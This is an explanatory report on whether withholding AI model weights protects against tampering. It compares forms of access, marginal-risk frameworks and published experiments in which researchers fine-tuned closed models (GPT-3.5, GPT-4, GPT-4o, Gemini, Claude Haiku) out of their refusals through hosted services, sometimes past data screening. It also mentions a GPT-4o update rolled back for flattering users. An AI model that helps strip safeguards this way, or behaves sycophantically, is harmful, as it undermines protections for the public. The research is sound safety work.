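# Does keeping AI model weights closed still make models harder to tamper with?

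## What withholding weights is meant to protect

A language model generates text from a prompt using billions of learned numbers called weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are open-weight, meaning anyone may download their weights. With closed-weight models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). Developers withhold weights partly for commercial reasons and partly for security, since a developer who holds the only copy can decide who may use the model and on what terms.

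A set of weights is a fairly portable file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document for two models that the company released openly, lists the larger model at 116.8 billion weights and 60.8 gibibytes. That model fits on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), but training it took 2.1 million hours of GPU time.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with the response the trainer wants. The software measures how improbable that response is under the model (the loss, L), calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves it a small step that way. Each weight w becomes w − η∇L, where η is the step size. After enough steps, the model also gives the wanted kind of response to new prompts. The procedure is the same whether the examples demonstrate legal drafting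 or compliance with harmful requests.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

Model-level safeguards are built into the weights, mainly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers can also try to keep a dangerous ability from forming, as OpenAI did when it filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of gpt-oss's training data. System-level safeguards run outside the model on the host's machines and include filters, logging and account bans.

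Claude Fable 5 uses system-level safeguards. In its June 2026 launch announcement, Anthropic described classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. At the same time, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, for a small group of approved users.

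Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without system-level safeguards such as filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filters are well worth releasing with an open model, but trivial for its users to disable. OpenAI warned that businesses building on gpt-oss may have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted models. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights, so they are the target of tampering.

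*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as modifying a model's weights or its latent representations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards without changing either, so the safeguards remain and the host can study the input and block it. Both open and closed models can be jailbroken. A tampered model needs no jailbreak, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that one person's modification can spread a compromised model to many users. Tampering can also be accidental, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes erodes safeguards.

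### The forms of access

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, treated release as a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Moving toward the open end makes outside audit and research easier and makes risks harder to control. Moving the other way concentrates power in the developer. Solaiman also separated what a developer hands over from whom it admits, so that either a hosted service or a download can be open to all or gated. For tampering, five forms of access matter:

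- Text output only. The user sends prompts and receives responses. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to all users this way.
- Hosted fine-tuning. The customer supplies example prompts and responses, and the provider trains a customized version on its own machines, as OpenAI explains in its guide to the service. OpenAI is now winding this down. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, it closed the service to newcomers in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs after January 6, 2027, though existing customized models keep running until OpenAI retires the models beneath them.
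- Vetted access. The provider checks who the user is and then relaxes some safeguards, while the weights stay put. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.
- Gated download. The developer releases the weights on conditions. Meta's Llama models are a loose example, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe their licence terms as restrictive but still class Llama 4 as open-weight.
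- Public download. Anyone may take the weights, as with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

Restricting who can download a model's weights is a weak safeguard. Solaiman called it unreliable as a technical mechanism because a recipient can pass the file on and the developer cannot monitor for this. Delaying the release can also fail. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

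### Four claims

*The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, credits closed models with three useful properties: the host can monitor them, the host can put guardrails on them, and users cannot modify them. OpenAI's model card adds one more, the power to revoke access. The security case for closed weights therefore makes four claims, which can fail separately:

1. Users cannot modify the model.
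2. The host can see misuse.
3. The host can add and update safeguards.
4. The host can revoke access.

All four concern control over the model. How much harm that control prevents depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it.

The simplest claim is that withholding weights prevents modification, since someone who can only send prompts cannot run a training step. Hosted fine-tuning is a partial exception, but it gives customers much less freedom than a downloaded copy would. The provider chooses the training method, can screen the examples and can repair or reject the result. Hossain and colleagues note that whole classes of defence that act during or after fine-tuning depend on this kind of central control.

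A developer needs records to see how its model is being used. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, partly to catch attacks that spread across many requests and might look harmless one at a time. Tse and colleagues write that once weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor deployments, spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. But a host that sees requests still has to infer their purpose, and Tse and colleagues grant that closed providers have only a narrow view of what customers go on to do with the model.

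Events in the summer of 2026 tested the other two claims on a live product. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. The models were back by July 1. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) described a new classifier in Fable 5 against the jailbreak technique that had prompted the government's action. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. A host that can update safeguards can therefore also loosen them, and outsiders have to rely on its judgement in either case.

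The developer of an open model can issue a fix, but it reaches only the people who choose to install it, and a malicious user has no reason to. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company rolled back an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. Platforms that host model files can take copies down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier for casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a saved or reposted copy.

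Set against the forms of access, the claims look like this, assuming that everything works as designed:

| Form of access | Can users modify the model? | Can the host see misuse? | Can the host update safeguards? | Can the host revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text output only | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Within the provider's limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted access | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
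| Gated download | Yes | No | Only for those who install them | On paper, through the licence |
| Public download | Yes | No | Only for those who install them | No |

### Measuring tamperability

Tse and colleagues list "tamperability" among the misuse risks of open-weight models, meaning that malicious actors can strip out safety features. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make tampering laborious. Tamperability is therefore more useful as a measure of how cheaply, reliably and covertly a given actor can tamper with a given model. This report assesses it by cost, skill, chance of detection and reversibility.

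Cost is the money and computing time the actor spends to get a working result. Not every attempt works, because clumsy fine-tuning can wreck a model. Hossain and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general ability. Cost rises steeply with model size. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated that just running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at reduced precision took at least eight GPUs at roughly $25,000 each, and that fully fine-tuning it took about eight times as much memory as loading it. Renting hardware, or using a method that trains only a small add-on to the weights, reduces the cost.

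Skill, the expertise an actor needs, is still a barrier for the largest open models, and Tse and colleagues expect the risk there to concentrate among well-resourced actors. But this barrier mainly hinders the first person to try. Once someone has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, the next user needs only the download and the means to run it.

The chance of detection is the probability that someone who can intervene notices the tampering. A provider of hosted fine-tuning has the customer's account, the training examples and a log of how the customer uses the finished model. When someone tampers with a downloaded copy on a private machine, the chance of detection is close to zero unless they publish the altered version or use it in a way that draws attention.

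Reversibility is whether anyone can withdraw the tampered model, or restore its safeguards, after the fact.

Tampering with a model can be cheap but reversible. Suppose a customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning service uploads a small file of examples to weaken GPT-3.5's refusals. The customer needs no hardware and pays for one short training job. The altered version exists only on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can switch it off. The company scheduled its fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 for shutdown on October 23, 2026, as a routine retirement. Making the same alteration to a downloaded gpt-oss-120b would take a GPU and some engineering, and nobody could withdraw the altered version.

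### Three ways around a closed model

Hosted fine-tuning bears on the claim that users cannot modify the model, because the provider itself runs the training steps on data the customer chose. Distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), bears on the claim that the host can add and update safeguards. The teacher's weights stay secret and unaltered, but someone else owns the student, and filters installed by the teacher's host don't apply to it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for aiming one of Fable 5's classifiers at distillation, warning that others could release near-frontier abilities without appropriate safeguards. Theft of the weights bears most directly on the power to revoke access, because closing an account doesn't stop a thief who runs the model on private hardware, but it also undermines the other three claims. Bengio and colleagues judge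 that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of an open release, potentially without any of the mitigations, and the thief would probably have a more capable model than any publicly available.

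## Frameworks that ask what a release adds

Withholding a model's weights prevents harm only if the people it shuts out can't get equally good help elsewhere. Safety engineers in older industries usually estimate how likely and how severe a harm is before and after protective measures are added. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that many AI developers now estimate marginal risk instead, comparing the risk with a model to the risk in some baseline situation. Much of the disagreement about closed weights arises because people have different baselines in mind.

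### Six steps for judging one kind of misuse

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method that much of the later work on marginal risk builds on. It is a position paper by 25 researchers, some of them from organisations that build or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. Each analysis covers one kind of misuse and goes through six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

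1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out and says who that someone is, since a lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and budgets.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Phishing, disinformation and attacks on infrastructure all happened before anyone could download a language model.
3. List the existing defences, both technical (spam filters) and legal (laws against distributing abusive images).
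4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats what Wikipedia already says adds nothing here. Nor does a phishing email add much if the filter catches it whoever wrote it.
5. Judge how easily society can defend against whatever is new. Defenders can adapt old protections or build new ones, sometimes with the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will take them up.

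Kapoor and colleagues then used these steps to check one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found six of the seven incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be correct, though it can't show by itself that open models have made society less safe.

They also worked through two cases. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but people could now fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and anyone could then use that model without skill. There were already victims. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, so nobody could recall them, and the more promising defence was to target the specialised copies and the images themselves.

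In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers had long had automated tools, defenders could run the same tools on their own code first, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. Their judgment assumed that better models would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence. Anthropic runs cyberattack classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which suggests that at least one developer isn't relying on that assumption. The 2024 judgment is now dated, but because Kapoor and colleagues stated the assumption in step 6, a later reader can see which part to redo. A host may also misjudge requests to find vulnerabilities, since security engineers look for them in their ordinary work.

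These six steps are not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say the framework has no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the risks, or to count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It covers only known kinds of misuse, and they left out scenarios in which AI systems seize control.

### Compared with what?

Kapoor and colleagues let the analyst choose the baseline: older technology, closed models, or some situation that doesn't exist yet. If the baseline is a closed release, they warn against assuming it is safe and tell the analyst to examine how well its safeguards work.

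Other researchers have used a range of baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world in which attackers have no language models, which is practical because historical incident rates exist for it. Human-uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with AI help, typically compare the model with internet search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list human performance, models from an earlier year, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model as baselines. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for most threats that AI worsens but didn't create, but says it is often unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and,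 if so, whose.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of online attack, whatever models exist. With no AI, 2% succeed, or 20 a year. With the open models already available, 5% succeed, or 50. A developer then publishes the weights of a better model. Attackers and defenders both use it, and 6% succeed, or 60.

The developer could have kept that model closed. If the safeguards held, defenders would have had the new model while attackers stayed with the older open ones. Suppose this would have cut the success rate to 4.5%, or 45 successful attacks a year. Now add a fine-tuning service to the closed model. Suppose 40% of attackers use it to train a compliant version, keep that version long enough to use it, and succeed 6% of the time, as they would have with the downloaded weights. The other 60% fall back on older open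 models and succeed 4.5% of the time. The total is 400 × 0.06 + 600 × 0.045 = 51 successful attacks a year.

| Baseline (invented figures) | Successful attacks a year in the baseline | Successful attacks a year after the open release | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Existing open models | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Same model kept closed, safeguards hold | 45 | 60 | 15 |
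| Same model kept closed, 40% of attackers fine-tune it into compliance | 51 | 60 | 9 |

So the same release adds 40, 10, 15 or 9 attacks a year, and all four figures are correct. A government worried about the total effect of AI on crime would want the 40. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights or host the model needs one of the bottom two rows, because hosting is the real alternative. The difference between those rows depends on f, the share of attackers who get hold of a compliant hosted version. Publishing adds 15 × (1 − f) attacks a year, which falls from 15 if no attackers get one to zero if they all do.

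The table gives the number of attacks rather than percentages, which also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues for absolute figures because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

Assessments of real releases depend just as much on the baseline. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on questions about the practical know-how behind biological risks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that two Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well, and that the best models came within five points of a human expert's estimated score. Compared with those two models, gpt-oss seems to add very little, but compared with a world without AI, the near-expert score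 would be the main finding. OpenAI concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this standard is "a moving target", which the company set internally and applied without outside oversight.

The choice of baseline also affects how hard developers work to protect weights they never meant to publish. According to Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 allows weaker security for a model if its abilities don't differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This makes some sense, since a thief gains little by stealing abilities that anyone can download. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of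 the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that is about right, keeping weights secret gives the most protection in a closed model's first months, and less and less after that.

### "The Open-Weight Paradox"

If f were close to 1, there would be little security reason to keep weights closed. Gomes (2026) argues for something close to this in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts from the main argument for restricting weights, that anyone who has them can fine-tune the safeguards away. But researchers have also fine-tuned away the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. The weakness therefore comes with access to fine-tuning, which Gomes says most commercial providers offer. A rule against publishing weights would stop people from removing safeguards on their own copy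 of a model, but not through a provider's fine-tuning service.

Gomes finds the same gap in European regulation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification is significant. Removing safeguards takes too little computing to meet any threshold for significance.

The paper's subtitle goes further and suggests that restriction may undermine safety. Gomes argues that people who can't get a model through approved channels turn to unapproved tools, offshore providers or smuggled chips, where oversight is minimal. Many countries can't train or host a frontier model, so without open weights they would depend on foreign services. Gomes cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months, and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected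 that their employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Both show people getting around restrictions, but on chips and workplace software. Neither measures how many would-be misusers find an equivalent when a developer withholds weights.

The argument's central claim, that open and closed models share a weakness, is sound. Kapoor and colleagues had already noted this in 2024, but they added that closed providers allow less modification and charge more for it. Whether the shared weakness makes the two equally risky depends on cost, visibility and reversibility.

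A closed model can be cheaper for a single attacker to tamper with than an open one, because the attacker needs no hardware and only a little money. But each new attacker has to repeat the process, with a new account and a file of examples that gets past the provider's checks. With open weights, one person can remove the safeguards and share the result. Özcan and colleagues report thousands of advanced open models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, including hundreds made from gpt-oss.

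Closed models have a clearer advantage in visibility. The provider may never check a customer's training file and prompts, or may misjudge them, but an investigator can still examine them. That is rarely possible when someone uses a copy of the model on a private machine.

Reversibility makes the largest difference, as the invented figures show. In the worst case for the closed model, every attacker obtains a compliant hosted version, so hosting and publishing both lead to 60 attacks a year. Suppose the provider notices after six months and closes the hole, which lowers the rate under hosting to 45 a year. Over two years, hosting then leads to 30 + 67.5 = 97.5 attacks and publishing leads to 120. Keeping the model closed prevents 22.5 attacks even though its safeguards failed completely. This advantage shrinks the longer the provider takes to notice, and it is zero if the provider never does.

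A provider can also stop offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing, which will close the route in Gomes's main example. Nobody can withdraw fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 2, the open model in the same experiments.

An open release can raise f for other companies' closed models, so f should not be treated as a fixed property of the closed service. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, and that these flaws are harder to find by probing a monitored service. Casper and colleagues add that open models expose more to attackers than closed models do, and that researchers know less about how to defend open models.

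The weakness that open and closed models share reduces the advantage of closed weights but doesn't remove it, and the size of the reduction depends on how the provider runs its service. The weakness seems a better reason to screen or restrict hosted fine-tuning than to publish weights.

Gomes concludes instead that control should move into the chips, and proposes three starting rules: chips should produce a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computing, the most capable models should run only on approved hardware, and governed chips should report their compliance at regular intervals. Gomes accepts that older chips would stay outside the system for years. The computing threshold in the first rule is a bigger problem, because fine-tuning that costs less than $0.20 would almost certainly fall below it. Gomes criticises the same gap in the European guidelines.

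Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter with a broader version of the argument. The letter warns that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. This is a good reason not to rely on closed models alone, which is all the letter claims on that point. It doesn't show that a breach of a closed model is as likely as tampering with an open one, or as hard to stop.

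### A framework written for open releases

Concordia AI and Z.AI approach the matter from the other side. Z.AI publishes the weights of its own frontier models, and the framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for the two organisations takes it as given that some such models will be open. It then works out how much extra caution that requires. Their assessment has four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where people run the model, for what purposes and under what oversight.
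- Threat source: whoever or whatever could set off harm, including malicious users, flaws in the model and mistakes by operators.
- Enabling capability: the abilities that a harmful plan depends on, above all those whose absence would stop it.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through DNA-synthesis screening or strong cybersecurity.

A release crosses the threshold when environment, threat and capability together outweigh resilience. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one country but not in another, or unacceptable now but acceptable in two years. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and give no formula for combining the dimensions. That is probably realistic, but without a formula, outsiders will find it hard to check whether a developer has applied the framework honestly.

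Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of actor within the threat dimension. Ordinary users don't modify the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers have a single machine and can use public fine-tuning software. Professional teams can fully retrain a model and build systems around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power on the scale of an AI developer. Tse and colleagues think that what passes between tiers matters more than any tier alone. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and repost it for ordinary users, and an assessment that rates each group only by its own skills would not account for this.

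The tiers largely explain why they think capability thresholds may need to be lower for open weights. A public download reaches all four tiers at once, and the developer can't admit some and refuse others. Copies also end up in places with no oversight. And an open developer has to judge the model by what a well-resourced actor could train it to do, whereas a closed developer can judge the system it runs, with refusals and monitoring switched on.

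Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast "is less clean in practice", because fine-tuning services can override the safeguards of hosted models too, and that the higher threshold for closed models assumes effective governance inside the company. If a provider sells fine-tuning, the system it runs includes whatever customers can train the model into before someone stops them, so by the framework's own reasoning the provider should test for that as well. Hosted fine-tuning would then get a threshold between those for a text-only service and for a download. Its exact level would depend on which tiers the provider's checks keep out, since an ordinary user is easier to keep out than a patient professional team with several accounts.

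Most of the framework concerns what to do with the result. Releases with broadly acceptable risk go ahead. Those in a middle zone go out in stages or to approved users, as Z.AI did at first with its model GLM-5.3, and those past a red line are postponed. The amount of testing depends on marginal risk relative to the best closed models. A release that exceeds them gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that matches them gets standard tests, and one well below them gets lighter testing. Because the best closed models keep improving, a model that would have needed an audit last year could need only light testing this year, even though its abilities, and what an attacker could do with them, are the same.

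### When small increments add up

The main objection to marginal risk is about this moving baseline. If regulators in the invented example approve any release that adds no more than 10 attacks a year to what existing open models allow, the release in the table passes and raises the total from 50 to 60. The next one passes too and raises it to 70. After five such releases, all within the rule, the total is 100, five times the level without AI.

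The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by Bengio, called this the "boiling frog" problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces it to a drift from "pre-AI" baselines, which leave out modern AI systems, to "post-AI" baselines, which include the riskiest models already available. Its review of developers' safety policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they meant. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* singles out open weights and calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the previous one.

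Competition speeds up the drift. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. The least careful company can then set the standard for everyone. They remark that no aviation regulator would let an airline cut safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers.

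Developers reply that if a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, one company's strict safeguards may burden it heavily without protecting anyone. Anthropic said in its policy at the time that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that case. OpenAI's policy set more conditions. To relax its safeguards, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

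Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can verify any of this, because companies struggle to measure even their own models' abilities and know little about a rival's safeguards. They also argue that one more unsafe model adds no risk of misuse only if bad actors know about the existing unsafe model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. All three conditions are doubtful, and the second matters particularly for closed weights, because moving from a polished hosted service to a downloaded model can take real effort. A closed model's safeguards can therefore keep some of their value even when an equally capable open model exists.

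Another reply is that banning one model doesn't contain a capability that others are about to reach. The R Street Institute, a think tank, makes this case in *Model Panic*, citing the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It argues that the shutdown mainly helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models with similar abilities. But an order that takes a popular hosted product away from users is quite different from a decision not to publish weights. The reply is also much stronger for the fifth model with a given ability than for the first, because the first open release raises the baseline for all the others.

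The arithmetic is also less certain because risk accumulates only if defences stand still. Both Kapoor and colleagues and Tse and colleagues expect open models to help defenders too. In the example, better defences after each release could hold the total at 60 or reduce it. Tse and colleagues say the outcome depends on whether defences spread faster than attackers' abilities grow. Which is faster has to be measured, and the answer probably varies by type of threat, because a software company can patch a flaw in days, while building public-health capacity takes years.

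Most people who raise the objection want to fix marginal risk and keep using it. The 2025 safety report recommends that companies or regulators first set a stable level of tolerable risk and then judge each increment against it. In the example, a ceiling of 70 attacks a year would allow the first two releases but not the third. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* proposes that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about risk factors and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues suggest periodically reviewing whether cumulative progress has shifted the right threshold.

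Setting a ceiling on risk is harder than making a comparison, though. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes are rare and evidence about them is thin, which is largely why developers turned to marginal risk. A ceiling also requires each developer to find out what its model could do if misused. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open weights. It reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026 and found that one family met all four and most met none.

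## Experiments on hosted fine-tuning of closed models

In the invented example of 1,000 attackers, the advantage of closed weights depended on f, the share of attackers who obtain a compliant hosted version. Since 2023, several research teams have trained such versions of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models through commercial customization services, for between $0.20 and about $245. Their results show what a capable customer could do, but f also depends on who may open an account, what the provider checks and which models it still lets customers train.

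### A fine-tuning job from upload to shutdown

The provider runs every stage of a hosted fine-tuning job, so it has several chances to stop the job. The stages below are based on guides from OpenAI and from Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service.

1. Opening an account. The provider decides who may train a model at all. It can check identities, require an application or turn newcomers away.
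2. Uploading the data. The customer sends a file of example prompts and responses, at least ten in OpenAI's service. The provider can screen the file and refuse it. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a guide from the time of GPT-4o, describes an automatic check for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content. If the content is too severe, the job fails and the customer pays nothing.
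3. Training. The customer picks a base model and a training method from a short menu, and the provider's software does the rest. The provider can mix its own safety examples into the customer's data.
4. Testing the result. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts, and blocks it if too many responses in any category fail. Microsoft runs a simulated conversation with the model for the same purpose.
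5. Use. Every prompt and response crosses the provider's machines, so the provider can filter them, log them and look for patterns across an account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers and cybersecurity checks among the protections that the company applies itself.
6. Shutdown. The provider can switch off the model or close the account. At OpenAI it would also have to switch off intermediate versions, because customers can use the model as it stood after each of the last three passes through the training data.

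How useful these chances are depends on the checks. OpenAI's 13 categories resemble the rules of a general content moderation system. None is specifically about biological weapons or cyberattacks, although the one for illegal acts presumably covers both. Both companies tell customers which categories a rejected job failed. Honest customers need this information to fix their data, but an attacker can learn from it too.

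Privacy also limits the checks. Microsoft promises to keep only the result of its evaluation, deployable or not, and not to store training data for that purpose. Customers with trade secrets will want this, but it leaves investigators with less evidence.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI already screened training data when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, but early attacks got through. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained the model on ten harmful requests paired with compliant responses, for less than $0.20. They then gave it 330 new harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each response from 1 to 5. The share of responses with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. They ran the same tests on the smallest version of Meta's open model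 Llama 2:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed), before and after | Llama 2 7B (open), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples without openly harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a harmless public dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a harmless public dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

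The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. Ten harmful examples did more damage to GPT-3.5, the closed model, than to Llama 2, the open one, but the comparison isn't fair because OpenAI set most of the training parameters for GPT-3.5, while the researchers set them for Llama 2. The ten-example run on Llama 2 updated the weights only five times. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that safety training makes only fairly superficial changes to a model.

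The last two rows matter most to honest customers. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions, and a company that used them to build a better assistant would have weakened the model's refusals without meaning to.

Qi and colleagues also tested some defences. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17% of the instructions and 21% of the responses in the 100 harmful examples, whereas GPT-4, given a written policy, gave all 100 the worst grade. Better screening of openly harmful data was therefore already possible in 2023. But neither tool flagged the ten examples in the third row. Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones cut the harmful rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, which is still more than ten times the original rate.

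GPT-4 was not much harder to tamper with. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, worked with OpenAI on an authorised test. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of safety training.) They fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples, with responses written by an uncensored version of an open model, Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 gave harmful help on 4 of 59 test prompts before fine-tuning and on 56 (94.9%) afterwards. Its general ability hardly changed, with its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, going from 82.0% to 81.3%.

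Zhan and colleagues estimated that repeating the whole process would cost less than $245, with about $63 going to training and most of the rest to paying people to write the harmful prompts. The attack also used an open model, Llama 2, to supply the harmful examples that made a much stronger closed model compliant.

OpenAI responded by filtering some harmful training prompts, although the team's examples still passed when they published. A month later, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a stricter screen blocked their harmful datasets for GPT-4 (*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, 2023). Fine-tuning on their harmless datasets, which passed the screen, still raised GPT-4's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on the five-point scale.

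In a January 2024 Stanford brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues drew a policy conclusion from the Qi team's results. They wrote that fine-tuning services bring the risk profile of closed models "closer to that of open models". They advised policymakers to focus more on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risks than on whether the weights are open. They also wanted providers to warn customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning.

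In places the brief makes the stronger claim that the risks are the same. Like Gomes's argument, this claim leaves out what a provider can do after the training, which the experiments didn't measure. Henderson and colleagues partly concede this when they write that closed models may be better suited to future defences, though with some loss of privacy for customers.

### Three closed models and one open model

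By 2025, closed providers offered stronger models for fine-tuning, and OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data. FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, tested whether this had solved the problem. Its paper *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso et al., February 2025) compared a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek's open model R1 with the strongest models that three closed providers let customers tune: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which customers tune through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. The team trained the models to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak, a method it calls jailbreak-tuning.

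The researchers scored the models with StrongREJECT, a test built from harmful requests in six categories. An AI judge gives refusals zero and scores other responses higher the more specific and convincing they are. Before tuning, all four models refused almost everything, and the highest score was 6%, for Gemini. After tuning, all four scored above 80%. Neither R1's ability to reason at length before responding nor the closed-model providers' checks around the training made much difference.

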